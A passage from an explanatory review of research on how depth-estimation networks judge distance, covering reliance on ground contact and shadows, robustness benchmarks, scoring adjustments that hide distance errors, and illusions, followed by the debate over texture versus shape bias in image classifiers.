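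This pointed to the bottom edge, where nearly every car in KITTI has a dark shadow. To measure its influence, they pasted the outline of a car into 60 background images and varied the thickness and brightness of the outline's lower edge. Once that edge was completely black and at least 13 pixels thick, the network's distance estimate came within 10% of its estimate for a realistically filled shape. An edge that thick would cover nearly a quarter of the height of the 54-pixel car in the worked example.

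A white edge did not work, although it contrasted with the road about as strongly as a black one. A black edge also gave a smaller error than an edge with realistic texture. These later measurements suggest that the network relies on something dark in particular. This changes the explanation in TU Delft's account, where de Croon attributes the missed fridge to too little contrast with the road.

As a last test, van Dijk and de Croon drew a black shadow under the fridge and the dog, and MonoDepth detected both. The fridge was too short in the depth map, ending at the horizontal gap between its two doors. The network had apparently treated the gap as the top of the object.

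### What the lower edge stands for

In the experiments, the networks' distance estimates depended on the position of an object's lower edge. In the earlier version of the study, van Dijk and de Croon say that MonoDepth estimates distance "with the assumption that objects rest on the ground". This is a natural interpretation, but other rules would give the same results on these images.

A network could associate each row of the image with a typical distance, without representing where objects touch the road. This fits the result for the upside-down photograph, where the lower half was still estimated as closer even though the road was at the top. But these distances can't be completely fixed, because the estimated depth of the road partly followed the horizon. A network could also find the depth of the road just below an object and assign that depth to the whole object. For a car standing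 on a flat road, all of these rules give the same distance.

A floating object could help to tell them apart, and the position-only images come close to showing one. The picture in the table could be a car 4.5 m tall standing 60 m away, or an ordinary car 20 m away with its lower edge 1.1 m above the road. The networks' estimates were roughly those for the giant car. But van Dijk and de Croon did not add the shadow that a car in the air would cast on the road beneath it. With a shadow there, a network that locates objects by dark regions might judge the distance from the shadow instead of from the body of the car. The researchers didn't test floating objects systematically, so their results don't show how far off a network would be for a car hanging from a tow truck.

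Ceilings would be another useful test. Van Dijk and de Croon cite a 1966 experiment by the psychologist William Epstein, in which people saw lower objects as farther away when the background looked like a ceiling. Objects attached to a ceiling do appear lower in the image the farther away they are, so a network that treats higher as farther would get their order backwards. Saunders, Vogiatzis and Manso (2023), in *Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation*, mention a picture of a cliff-side, where height in the image would also be a poor guide to distance.

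The evidence about shadows is stronger in one respect, because detection failed when van Dijk and de Croon removed the dark edge and worked again when they added it. The regularity is also easy to find in the data, since KITTI contains only dry, sunny, daytime images, as Saunders and colleagues note. Still, van Dijk and de Croon thought of shadows only after the fridge had disappeared and they had gone through several other explanations.

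### Pasted pictures and a single dataset

A pasted object can differ from a real one in its lighting, sharpness and borders, and a network might respond to those differences instead of the intended change. The control images address this concern well for cars, because they contained the same kind of pasting and three of the four networks still estimated the right relative distances.

The fridge and the dog had no such control. A real fridge would darken the road beneath it, but the pasted one did not. Geometrically, a white shape with no shadow could even be a large mark painted on the asphalt, in which case flat road would be the right answer. The experiment therefore shows that MonoDepth misses cut-outs without shadows, but it doesn't show how often the network would miss a real fridge. Testing that would require photographs of real objects under different lighting.

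The pasting method also used the same horizon for every image, although the real horizon moves by about 10 pixels. This hardly matters for a nearby car, but a car at 60 m is only 19.8 pixels below the horizon, so a 10-pixel error changes the ground rule's distance to 40 or 121 m. The estimates at large relative distances are therefore less certain than those near 1.0, though averaging over many scenes should help. The horizon error can't explain the size-only result, because the contact point did not move in those images.

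All the test images came from KITTI. Van Dijk and de Croon take the four networks' agreement as a sign that the behaviour does not depend strongly on architecture or training method. This seems right for the range of networks they tried, but they did not compare networks trained on different kinds of scenes. Even another driving dataset might not have been different enough for that comparison. According to *ViewpointDepth* (2024), public driving datasets vary the scenery and weather but usually keep the vehicle type and camera position fixed.

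Rendered scenes avoid some of these problems because the experimenter knows the true distance of every object. Zou and Marttinen later used such scenes to set size, height in the image and depth independently.

### Training data or network design

Van Dijk and de Croon did not determine why the networks rely on vertical position, but they suggested two likely causes. The training images might vary too little, in which case more varied images should help. Or the cause might be the convolutional architecture, whose filters detect a pattern anywhere in the image, but not at every size.

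The second explanation is incomplete, because such filters don't by themselves register which row the lower edge is in. The network has to get this information from elsewhere, perhaps from the borders of the image or the layout of the road. In his dissertation, van Dijk adds a reason that has more to do with the data. When the camera's height and angle are nearly constant, position may give more accurate distances than size, because real cars and trucks vary in size.

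Later work supports the first explanation for camera tilt. In *Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation of Untextured Indoor Rotated Scenes*, Keltjens, van Dijk and de Croon (2021) trained networks on indoor images with and without rotation. The network trained on level images got steadily worse as the camera leaned farther sideways, while the one trained on images with both kinds of tilt performed about equally well at all angles. So a network can learn to handle tilt if it sees enough of it. It remains unknown how the network does this, and the experiment did not test whether it had begun to use apparent size.

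In *Excavating the Potential Capacity of Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2021) tried to weaken the dependence on vertical position. They reasoned that nearly every training image contains this cue, while other cues appear less often. During training, they replaced the lower part of an image with the lower part of another, and half the time they also swapped the upper and lower parts. They made the same change to both pictures from a camera pair, so the sideways shifts between the two still matched.

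The average error on KITTI fell from 10.7% to 10.2%. Other ways of altering training images, such as cutting out patches or mixing in rectangles from other pictures, gave errors of 10.5% or more, which fits the idea that breaking the link between height and distance has a benefit of its own. But Peng and colleagues report benchmark scores without repeating the test with pasted cars, and a network can improve its score and still judge distance from the same edge. Saunders and colleagues combined similar cutting and shuffling with artificial rain, fog and darkness, so their results don't isolate the effect on this cue either.

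Van Dijk notes that one group tried to strengthen the dependence on vertical position, because it is a good guide to depth under the right conditions. Others kept the cue and added the information needed to use it, either by giving the network the camera's angle as an extra input or by estimating the ground plane from the image.

*How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?* (Mortimer and Wünsche, 2023) reproduced the original MonoDepth results and then tested DPT, which combines convolutional layers with a transformer. The transformer lets distant parts of an image influence each other directly. Changing size alone had no effect on DPT either. But DPT depended less on the contact point than MonoDepth did, and it detected the fridge even without a shadow.

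Mortimer and Wünsche point out that DPT had also trained on a larger mixture of datasets before its final training on KITTI, so either its design or the extra data could explain why it detected the fridge. Separating the two would require training both designs on the same images, once with a fixed camera and once with a varied one, and then pasting in the cars again.

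## Current depth models under changed cameras, scenes and painted illusions

The networks that van Dijk and de Croon tested learned depth from road scenes, whereas current models learn from far more varied images. Liu and colleagues describe foundation models for depth, which are large models that work on new kinds of scene without retraining, and report that the latest ones train on tens of millions of images. No single camera height fits all these images, so a model can't estimate depth correctly across them by assuming KITTI's height of 1.65 m. Other regularities probably remain in the training images. Most people hold a camera level, most desks are flat, and what looks like a hole in the pavement is usually a hole.

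### Changing one thing in a rendered scene

In *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations*, Nugent, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested nine recent models on Procedural Depth Evaluation, a benchmark of scenes generated by a computer program. Because the program builds each scene, it supplies the true depth of every pixel and lets the researchers change one aspect of the scene at a time. They made 38 scenes, each with a chair, desk, cabinet, fish or cactus as the main object. Twelve types of change, with up to 60 settings each, produced 13,693 variations.

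Three of the changes affect the camera. It can roll around its line of sight, point in another direction, or perform a dolly zoom, in which the focal length changes while the camera moves so that the object stays about the same size in the picture. The other changes include altering the lighting or materials, placing bars in front of the object, and turning, moving, enlarging or deforming it.

Nugent and colleagues wanted to measure robustness as well as accuracy. Suppose a scene has $N$ altered versions. Let $e_0$ be the average error of a model's depth map for the original scene, as a percentage of the true distance, and $e_1$ to $e_N$ the errors for the altered versions. Let $\mu$ be the mean of all these errors, and let $c_i$ be the average difference, also in per cent, between the depth map for version $i$ and the one for the original scene. The two measures of robustness are

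$$\sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=0}^{N}(e_i-\mu)^2, \qquad \kappa = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_i^2.$$

A low $\sigma$ means that the model's accuracy is stable, so it is about equally wrong in every version. A low $\kappa$ means that the model is self-consistent, so it gives about the same answer in every version. Self-consistency is stricter, because a model that places a chair's legs 2% too near in one light and 2% too far in another is equally wrong both times but has changed its answer. Measuring $\kappa$ only makes sense when the object's true depths stay the same, or change in a way that the researchers can undo.

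Averaged over the nine models, the instability $\sigma$ was 0.55 for the dolly zoom, 0.42 for rolling the camera, 0.31 for turning the object, 0.26 for moving it and 0.18 for changing the lighting. Rolling the camera caused this much instability even though it removes no information about the object. When the roll angle was large, Depth Pro, the most accurate of the nine models overall, predicted that the middle of a fish was closest to the camera, when its head was. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that depth networks can depend on a level horizon.

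Nugent and colleagues also made a few objects by hand with shapes that real ones don't have. For a desk with a bump on its top, UniDepthV2 predicted an almost flat desk. Depth Pro showed the bump but got its size wrong. One desk is little evidence, but we would expect the flat prediction from a model trained only on flat desks.

### How a score can cancel a wrong distance

Because one image doesn't determine the overall scale, researchers usually adjust a depth map before they score it. Nugent and colleagues look for the two numbers $a$ and $b$ that bring

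$$d^* = a\,d + b$$

as close as possible to the true depths, where $d$ is the model's estimate, and then compute the error of $d^*$. For models that output disparity, they make the same adjustment to the disparity. Their appendix specifies that they fit $a$ and $b$ on the same pixels that they score. For the main results, those are the pixels of the object alone.

This is a fair way to measure whether a model gets an object's shape right, but it can hide an error in the object's distance. Suppose the raised object from the earlier worked example extends from 20.0 to 21.5 m, and a model places all of it 8.7 m too far away. Setting $a = 1$ and $b = -8.7$ removes the error. Adjusting only the scale leaves an error of at most about 1%. So a model could make the ground rule's 43% mistake and still get a nearly perfect score.

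Because of the adjustment, the resizing test can't show whether a model uses the size rule. Nugent and colleagues enlarged the object and moved the camera until the object covered exactly the same pixels as before, so the larger object is farther away. A model that relies on the ordinary size of chairs might still place the enlarged chair at its old distance. Its score would not drop, because the adjustment removes any factor common to all the object's pixels. The nine models were as stable in this test as under new lighting, but their scores don't show whether their predictions reflected the change in distance.

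The choice of adjustment also affects which changes look difficult. Nugent and colleagues scored five of the models both ways, and the table gives these models' average instability for seven of the changes.

| Change | Scale and shift adjusted | Scale only adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly zoom | 0.50 | 1.17 |
| Camera rolled | 0.39 | 1.64 |
| Every material swapped | 0.38 | 1.77 |
| Object turned | 0.30 | 0.88 |
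| Object moved | 0.25 | 1.07 |
| Lighting changed | 0.18 | 0.92 |
| Object enlarged | 0.18 | 0.65 |

The camera changes still disturb the models more than changes to lighting or the object's pose. But the dolly zoom was twice as disruptive as moving the object, and is now only slightly more disruptive. Swapping every material is now the most disruptive change. The average error of the five models also doubles, from 1.6% to 3.3%.

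The same adjustment weakens some reassuring evidence. *Zero-Shot Monocular Depth Estimation for Visual Perception in Lower-Limb Prostheses* (2026) describes a test of four foundation models on images from a camera at knee height. Judged by eye, the depth maps kept the layout of the scene, but the numerical scores were calculated after a least-squares adjustment. The ground rule multiplies by camera height, so a model that assumed a height of 1.5 m for a camera at 0.5 m would make every distance three times too long. The adjustment would remove this error from the scores.

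*AerialMetric* (2026) reports that Depth Pro, ZoeDepth, UniDepth V2 and MoGe-2 often get absolute distances in metres wrong in drone pictures. When the researchers turned the depth maps into 3D models, façades sloped and flat ground curved. They attribute these distortions to wrong assumptions about the camera's field of view. In their examples, a version of MoGe-2 that they adapted to aerial images restored upright façades and flat ground.

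### One dashcam, ten positions

*ViewpointDepth* measured how changing only the camera's mounting affects depth error. Two identical dashcams filmed the same drives from the windscreen of a van in Georgia, in the United States. One stayed near the mirror, 1.78 m above the road, while the other was moved every week, to ten positions in all. Because the drives were the same, the difference in error between the cameras comes mostly from the viewpoint. The model was MonoViT, trained on KITTI, so it is closer to the networks of 2019 than to a foundation model.

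MonoViT gives depth only up to an unknown scale. The researchers used one scale factor for all positions, because a separate factor for each image or position would have hidden any overall change in the distances. In the worst position, with the camera pitched by 16 degrees, turned 5 degrees to the side and moved 65 cm across, the average error rose from 18.9% to 46.8%. The model placed objects at roughly half the distance it gave for the fixed camera.

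Lowering the camera by 30 cm alone had almost no effect, raising the error only from 18.3% to 18.5%. A network that applied the ground rule with a fixed camera height would have made every distance about 20% too long, but MonoViT's scale changed by only about 2%. Like the detector that Kumar and colleagues tested at different heights, it can't have been using the rule in its simplest form. Pitch mattered more, which the researchers see as confirmation that depth models use vertical position. But height and pitch also interact. When the camera had the same pitch and sideways turn as in the worst position but was 35 cm lower, the error was only 25.4%.

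Further training on the van's own footage hardly helped in the worst position, where the error was still 44.5%. All that footage came from the fixed camera at a single angle, so the model had no examples from which to learn what a change of angle does.

The study's measure of true distance itself assumes that objects rest on a flat road. Instead of using a laser scanner, the researchers estimated distance from the bottom edge of each detected object and a map from image points to the road. On KITTI, this method ranked objects by distance in nearly the same order as a laser did, with a rank correlation of 0.97. But it would place a car on a trailer too far away, just as the ground rule does, so a model that made the same mistake would appear correct.

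### Giving the model its camera height

Koledić, Petrović and colleagues (2024), in *GVDepth*, kept the ground rule and made its constants visible. Their version also allows for a camera with pitch $\theta$. With $c$ for the row at the optical centre of the image, and the earlier symbols for the rest, it is

$$Z = \frac{fY}{(y-c)\cos\theta - f\sin\theta}.$$

When $\theta$ is zero, this is the ground rule with the horizon at row $c$.

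For each pixel, the network estimates the row $y$ at which that point of the scene would appear if it dropped straight down to the ground. The formula then converts the row into depth in metres, using the actual camera's focal length, height and pitch. Moving the camera to a truck changes $Y$ in the formula but leaves the network the same. A second output handles the size rule similarly, by estimating depth for a standard focal length and rescaling it for the real one.

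The network also estimates an uncertainty for each of the two depths, and the final depth is

$$D = \frac{\Sigma_Y D_F + \Sigma_F D_Y}{\Sigma_Y + \Sigma_F},$$

where $D_Y$ and $D_F$ are the depths from the ground rule and the size rule, and $\Sigma_Y$ and $\Sigma_F$ are their uncertainties. Suppose a raised object has a ground-rule depth of 28.7 m and a size-rule depth of 20 m. With equal uncertainties, the result is 24.4 m. If the network is four times as uncertain about the ground rule, it is 21.7 m.

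Koledić and colleagues trained four versions on KITTI and tested them on five driving datasets, each with its own camera setup. The table gives the average metric depth error as a percentage of the true distance, with no adjustment of the predictions to fit the true depths.

| Tested on | Plain network | Size rule | Ground rule | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 6.0 | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
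| DrivingStereo | 25.6 | 12.0 | 10.4 | 10.2 |
| DDAD | 16.1 | 14.2 | 14.3 | 11.8 |
| Waymo | 31.6 | 19.1 | 13.4 | 14.3 |
| Argoverse | 46.3 | 10.5 | 14.7 | 10.5 |

On KITTI itself, the four versions perform almost equally well, so an in-distribution test would give little reason to prefer one. On Argoverse, the plain network's error is more than four times that of the version with both rules. The plain network had also trained on randomly cropped and resized images, which imitate different cameras. This wasn't enough, because without the camera's parameters the network couldn't reliably infer which camera had taken an image.

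Larger models can have the same problem. UniDepth was trained on 3 million images and estimates the camera's properties from the picture. In Koledić and colleagues' test on DDAD's other cameras, its error was 72% for a front-left camera and 56% for the rear one. Metric3D, which uses the known focal length, had errors of 15% and 11% on the same cameras. Koledić and colleagues could not explain why UniDepth's estimates were so inaccurate for these cameras.

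A stated assumption can still be wrong. The method depends on accurate calibration, and the researchers had to recalibrate the height and pitch of the cameras because the datasets' values were missing or sometimes inaccurate. As the road departed further from a plane, the errors of the ground-rule and size-rule versions grew in a similar way, so uneven ground was less of a problem than one might expect. However, Kumar and colleagues, whose detector also uses the ground, point out that KITTI is mostly flat, so it's an easy dataset for this test.

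Koledić and colleagues also did not test objects off the ground. Their representation allows a correct answer for such an object, because the network can output the row of the road beneath it instead of the row of its lower edge. But the network has to find that row, and driving images offer few examples to learn this from. In one example, the network's uncertainty about the ground rule was higher for a car whose contact point was not visible. Its uncertainty might be lower for an object in the air with a clear lower edge.

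### Paintings that look solid

A street painting of a pit tests a different assumption, that shading and perspective come from real shapes. Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025), in *The 3D Mirage*, collected 468 photographs of pavement art, murals and large advertisements that create an illusion of depth, and marked the painted surfaces by hand. They cut four smaller views from each photograph, each with the painting filling at least 40% of the frame. The painted surface is the same in the full photograph and the smaller views, so a model should find the same smooth shape in each.

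They had no measured depths, so they scored the bumps that a model adds to the marked surface. For three neighbouring pixels with depths $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$, the second difference is $d_1 - 2d_2 + d_3$. It is zero on an even slope and large at a bump or an edge. To compute the deviation score, they put the depths on a common scale and sum the largest second differences in the full and cropped views. A second score measures how much the two views disagree.

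Every model had a high deviation score. Depth Anything V2 (large) scored 995, Depth Pro 649 and Marigold 1,427. When the researchers used an image editor to remove the paintings from four of the scenes, the score for those scenes fell from 861 to 54, so the measure responds to the illusion. Bumps were usually stronger in the cropped views, which suggests that the surroundings help the models recognise a flat surface. A person who saw only the crop might also be fooled, since it may contain nothing that distinguishes a painted pit from a real one.

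The ranking of the models means less than the general result. The first Depth Anything scored 495, about half as much as its successor, and Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the newer model drawing its false shapes more sharply. The score can also miss smooth errors, because they contain no bumps. For example, one outdoor version of Depth Anything V2 sometimes replaced a painting on the ground with a patch of constant depth, in effect an upright wall, which would be a serious error for a car.

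To repair Depth Anything V2, the researchers trained about 4 million added parameters and kept the original ones unchanged. One part of the training objective penalised bumps inside the marked areas and pulled those areas towards planes fitted to the surrounding surface. Another part kept the rest of each depth map close to the original. On 47 photographs held back from training, the deviation score fell by 94%, to 59.

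This number is weak evidence by itself, because the training penalised the same kind of bumps that the score counts. When the researchers simply retrained the model's encoder, the score fell even further, to 28, but the model could pick the nearer of two points in ordinary photographs only 58.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. The full repair kept this accuracy at 96.1%, and it also worked on a separate set of illusions with measured depths. It transferred less well to ZoeDepth and Marigold, where the score fell by 43% and 44%.

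The repaired model has probably learned that pavement with a picture of a hole on it is flat. This assumption is better for street art but would be dangerous if the model also applied it to real holes. Nguyen and colleagues did not test potholes, kerbs or speed bumps, which they list as future work.

### When a second camera helps

The separate set came from *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* by Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025). Their dataset has almost 3,000 scenes and covers paintings, printed pictures, videos on screens, holograms and mirrors. Most of it is web videos and generated videos for training. The test set has 617 real images of paintings, pictures and screens, with distances measured by a depth camera. For glass and mirrors, they used the existing Booster dataset.

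Yao and colleagues conclude that illusions fool both one-camera and two-camera methods. Their results show that this happens on different surfaces. The table gives the percentage of pixels whose disparity is wrong by more than two pixels.

| Method | Input | Paintings, pictures, screens | Booster, transparent parts | Booster, other parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 | one image | 61.5 | 78.0 | 47.3 |
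| VGGT | several images | 53.3 | 72.2 | 32.3 |
| RAFT-Stereo | two images | 24.3 | 67.8 | 13.1 |
| Yao and colleagues' method | two images | 26.7 | 56.8 | 10.1 |

RAFT-Stereo matches points between two pictures. A painting is easy to match, and the matches show that it is flat. The method fails on glass and mirrors because the points it matches can belong to a reflection or to something behind the surface. It is also unclear which depth is correct for glass, which is the subject of *One Scene, Two Depths*.

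Surprisingly, VGGT's result is much closer to that of the single-image model, even though VGGT receives more than one view and so has the evidence that a painting is flat. Yao and colleagues describe this as a strong bias towards single-image cues. If they are right, adding a camera doesn't remove a hidden prior unless the model gives enough weight to the extra view.

Their own method combines stereo matching with Depth Anything V2 and uses a vision-language model to predict where stereo is unreliable, for example on glass. It improves on stereo for transparent surfaces, but its depth is still wrong at more than half of their pixels. On paintings, pictures and screens, it does no better than plain stereo, even though it was trained on illusions.

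### Accurate models make similar errors

People also misjudge distance in pictures, so a model's mistakes could be the same ones people make. In *Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Human-Likeness*, Kubota and Fukiage (2025) compared 69 depth models with human judgements on 652 KITTI images and 654 from NYU Depth V2. About 3,000 people estimated distances in metres at 16 points per image, with 18 or 19 usable answers per image on average. They then compared models with people on the part of each estimate that the true depth did not explain.

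People's errors were highly consistent, with a corrected correlation between two random halves of the participants of 0.94 on KITTI and 0.96 on NYU. Most models made errors that partly resembled the human ones, but far less closely than people's errors resembled each other. The most human-like models had middling accuracy. The most accurate models resembled each other instead, despite their different designs. People also tended to judge points low in the picture as too near, and the models showed this bias less consistently.

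If accurate depth models share their errors, agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right. But the study can't show which assumptions the models share. Kubota and Fukiage note that similar errors can come from different cues, and they recommend experiments that manipulate the cues directly. They also adjusted scale and shift for each image, so their comparison would not reveal an error in overall distance. Models' scores for resemblance to people correlated at only 0.28 between the two datasets, so a model's score on one was a weak guide to its score on the other.

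### The missing test of floating objects

No published study appears to have measured the distances that current depth models give to objects lifted off the ground. The fish in Nugent and colleagues' scenes presumably swim clear of the bottom, but the adjustment on the object's own pixels would cancel any error in the fish's distance. It therefore remains unknown whether training on tens of millions of varied images has weakened the dependence on ground contact that van Dijk and de Croon found.

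The nearest experiment tested vision-language models, which answer in words. Zou and Marttinen showed them pairs of rendered objects and asked which object was closer. Some pairs were cue conflicts, in which height in the picture or apparent size suggested the wrong object. Researchers could give a depth network the same pictures. They would have to scale its predictions using the floor, or set one scale for the whole model, and leave the objects out of the adjustment so that it doesn't hide the error.

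## Texture or shape: how the test design changes the finding

An edited image can mislead the people who use it to study a model. For example, researchers have tested similar image classifiers with differently edited images and reached opposite conclusions about whether the classifiers recognise objects by texture or by shape.

### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs) rely more on shape or texture to classify images. Many researchers had thought that CNNs combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes, but some results did not fit this view. For example, CNNs could still classify images with scrambled shapes but did badly on sketches.

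The researchers first removed texture by turning photographs into black silhouettes and outline drawings. The networks did much worse than people on these images. The networks might have needed texture, or they might have failed because their training included nothing that looked like a silhouette. The researchers therefore wanted images that looked more like photographs but contained contradictory cues.

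They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. From 160 pictures of objects and 48 pictures of textures, they made 1,280 images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Ten people saw each image briefly and clicked on one of 16 icons, for categories such as cat, bottle and truck. The instructions mentioned neither shape nor texture. Four networks chose from the same categories. If $n_s$ answers match the shape and $n_t$ match the texture, the shape bias is

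$$\frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}.$$

Shape bias was 95.9% for people, but 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Other participants still showed a substantial shape bias when the researchers told them to ignore the shapes.

Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the networks classify by local texture, whereas people use global shape. They traced this to the training data. When they trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings, its shape bias rose to 81%, so this kind of network can learn to use shape. Classifying ordinary ImageNet pictures may require little use of shape, since even a network that could combine information only within patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of them.

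### Problems with the repainted images

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises three objections to this experiment. First, the textures were not pure. The "bottle" texture, for instance, was a picture of many bottles side by side, so it also contained their shapes and colours. Second, style transfer spread the texture over the background too, which gave it a larger area than the shape and probably made it easier for the networks to use. Third, people answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

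Some evidence supports the second objection. In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022), fading the background texture in the original images raised the shape bias of every model tested. Geirhos and colleagues had also made a control set of object silhouettes cut from sheets of texture and placed on a white background. The networks' texture bias was weaker on these images, although the researchers found them harder to interpret.

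The images may also be hard to recognise. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in them. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, people's agreement was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture. When CNNs could choose from all 1,000 ImageNet labels, on average 4% of their answers matched the shape and 21% matched the texture. About three quarters matched neither, and the shape bias is calculated without those answers.

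The ratio also doesn't measure how well a model uses either cue. As Kim and colleagues point out, a model that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20%. The ratio can therefore mislead someone who is comparing models or tracking progress. When the researchers stored networks' numbers with fewer bits, the networks seemed to prefer shape more on the original test. The researchers' own test, which scores the two cues separately, showed that the networks got worse at using both.

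In a test with new, cleaner pictures of shapes and textures, a standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the original pictures. This near-even result doesn't settle the dispute, because the researchers chose ten categories with a distinctive shape and ten with a distinctive texture. A different choice of categories could have shifted the preference toward shape or texture.

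### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues argue that forcing a model to choose between conflicting cues measures its preference, meaning which cue decides the answer when two cues disagree. They say people usually care instead about reliance, which is how much a model's accuracy on ordinary images depends on a cue. To measure reliance, they weakened one cue at a time and left the others as intact as they could.

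The researchers took 800 photographs from 16 categories. They disrupted global shape by cutting each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up local shape, such as a wheel or an ear. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people took the same test. They chose from written category names instead of icons and could answer "not clear".

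The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| Tested | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
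| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

ViT is a transformer, and the CLIP version learned from pictures paired with captions. The other networks in the table are convolutional.

The basic ResNet-50 lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy when local shape was disrupted, but only a fifth when texture was weakened by smoothing. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs have no inherent texture bias and rely mainly on local shape. However, this conclusion depends on the finer grid. With the 3 by 3 grid, the same network lost slightly less accuracy than it did from smoothing.

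Training ResNet-50 with the modern recipe, which uses more varied image alterations and a longer schedule, more than doubled its score on the 6 by 6 grid. ViT's results were close to those of this improved ResNet-50, so transformers don't seem to be inherently more shape-oriented than convolutional networks. CLIP's results were the closest to people's.

The finding also depends on the kind of image. Burgert and colleagues ran similar tests with ResNet-50 networks on five datasets each of ordinary photographs, medical images and aerial or satellite images. Networks for ordinary photographs depended most on local shape. Those for medical images tended to depend more on colour, which is informative in pictures of skin or stained tissue, though not in greyscale chest X-rays. Networks for aerial and satellite images were the most sensitive to loss of texture, probably because fields and residential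 areas look like repeating patterns. Results also varied between classes within ImageNet. The 6 by 6 shuffle hurt recognition more than smoothing did for 88% of classes, but recognition of zebras, spider's webs and stone walls, among others, depended unusually little on local shape.

### How one classifier can give both results

A hypothetical classifier adds up points for each category and picks the one with the highest total. A category gets 4 points if its shape is present and 5 if its texture is. In these pictures, the background also gives 3 points to "chair".

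| Image | Cat | Elephant | Chair | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 9 | 0 | 3 | cat |
| Cat shape with elephant texture | 4 | 5 | 3 | elephant |
| Cat with texture removed | 4 | 0 | 3 | cat |
| Cat with shape removed | 5 | 0 | 3 | cat |
| Cat with texture and half the shape removed | 2 | 0 | 3 | chair |
| Cat with texture and shape removed | 0 | 0 | 3 | chair |

If every conflict image works like the second row, the classifier follows texture 100% of the time, even though it gives texture only slightly more weight than shape. Removing either cue alone doesn't hurt its performance, so it looks balanced in a suppression test. Both results are correct, because the conflict test measures which cue the classifier prefers and the suppression test measures how much it relies on each one.

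Suppression can also mislead. Because either cue can stand in for the other, someone who saw only the third and fourth rows might think that neither mattered. Removing both reveals the dependence. Burgert and colleagues removed cues in pairs and found that networks for ordinary photographs kept the most accuracy when only shape remained, less when only texture remained, and almost none when only colour remained.

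The fifth row describes an imprecise edit. If an experimenter meant to remove only texture but also removed half the shape, the classifier's wrong answer would look like evidence that it relies on texture.

### Matching the strength of the edits

Shuffling a picture also adds sharp borders between the pieces, which ordinary photographs don't have. To test the effect of these borders, Burgert and colleagues copied them from a shuffled picture onto the unshuffled original. With an 8 by 8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 scored 54.0% with the borders alone and 6.9% with the full shuffle, so the borders explain a large part of the effect but not all of it. With a 4 by 4 grid, the ResNet-50 with modern training scored 87.0% with the borders alone and 83.7% with the full shuffle, so the borders could account for most of the loss. The copied borders also interrupt some outlines, which makes it hard to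 fully separate the effect of unfamiliar borders from that of damaged shapes.

Researchers also don't know how much smoothing is equivalent to a given amount of shuffling. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, show why simple measures of image change aren't enough to work this out. Moving a picture sideways by five pixels sharply lowers the scores that Burgert and colleagues used to check for loss of shape, though the object is just as recognisable.

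They propose matching edits by how much each one blurs the differences between categories. They describe every picture with a fixed set of measurements that involves no neural network, and calculate $J$, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by an edit is then

$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{edited}}}{J_{\text{original}}}.$$

If $J$ falls from 2.0 to 1.5, the damage is 0.25. To disrupt shape, they warped the pictures smoothly, which avoids the sharp borders that shuffling creates. To weaken texture, they used an ordinary blur. At equal damage, all five CNNs they tested kept less accuracy under blur than under warping, which suggests that the networks rely more on texture than on shape.

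Jiang and colleagues attribute this to matching the damage, but the new edits probably explain part of it. At one representative setting, four of the five CNNs already did worse under blur without any matching. An ordinary blur also softens outlines more than the filter Burgert and colleagues used in their main test. When they checked both on one measure of edge preservation, the blur scored 0.58 and the filter 0.86. SDI equalises the total damage but doesn't identify which cue the damage affected, so a network that relies on outlines could also do badly under blur.

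### The defence of texture bias

Geirhos's team does not appear to have published a reply, but others have defended the original finding. In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, Kayyam (2026) argues that texture bias comes from convolution itself, because the filters respond to small regions and later steps discard the exact positions of the detected features. Kayyam criticises Geirhos and colleagues for texturing the background, and Burgert and colleagues for leaving traces of the cues they meant to remove.

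To avoid both problems, Kayyam trained small networks on tiny pictures of striped squares and dotted circles, at random positions and sizes. Shape or texture alone was enough to solve the training task. When Kayyam swapped the textures, the networks' answers matched the texture rather than the shape. The networks also did better on pictures with only texture than on pictures with only shape, so the two kinds of test agreed.

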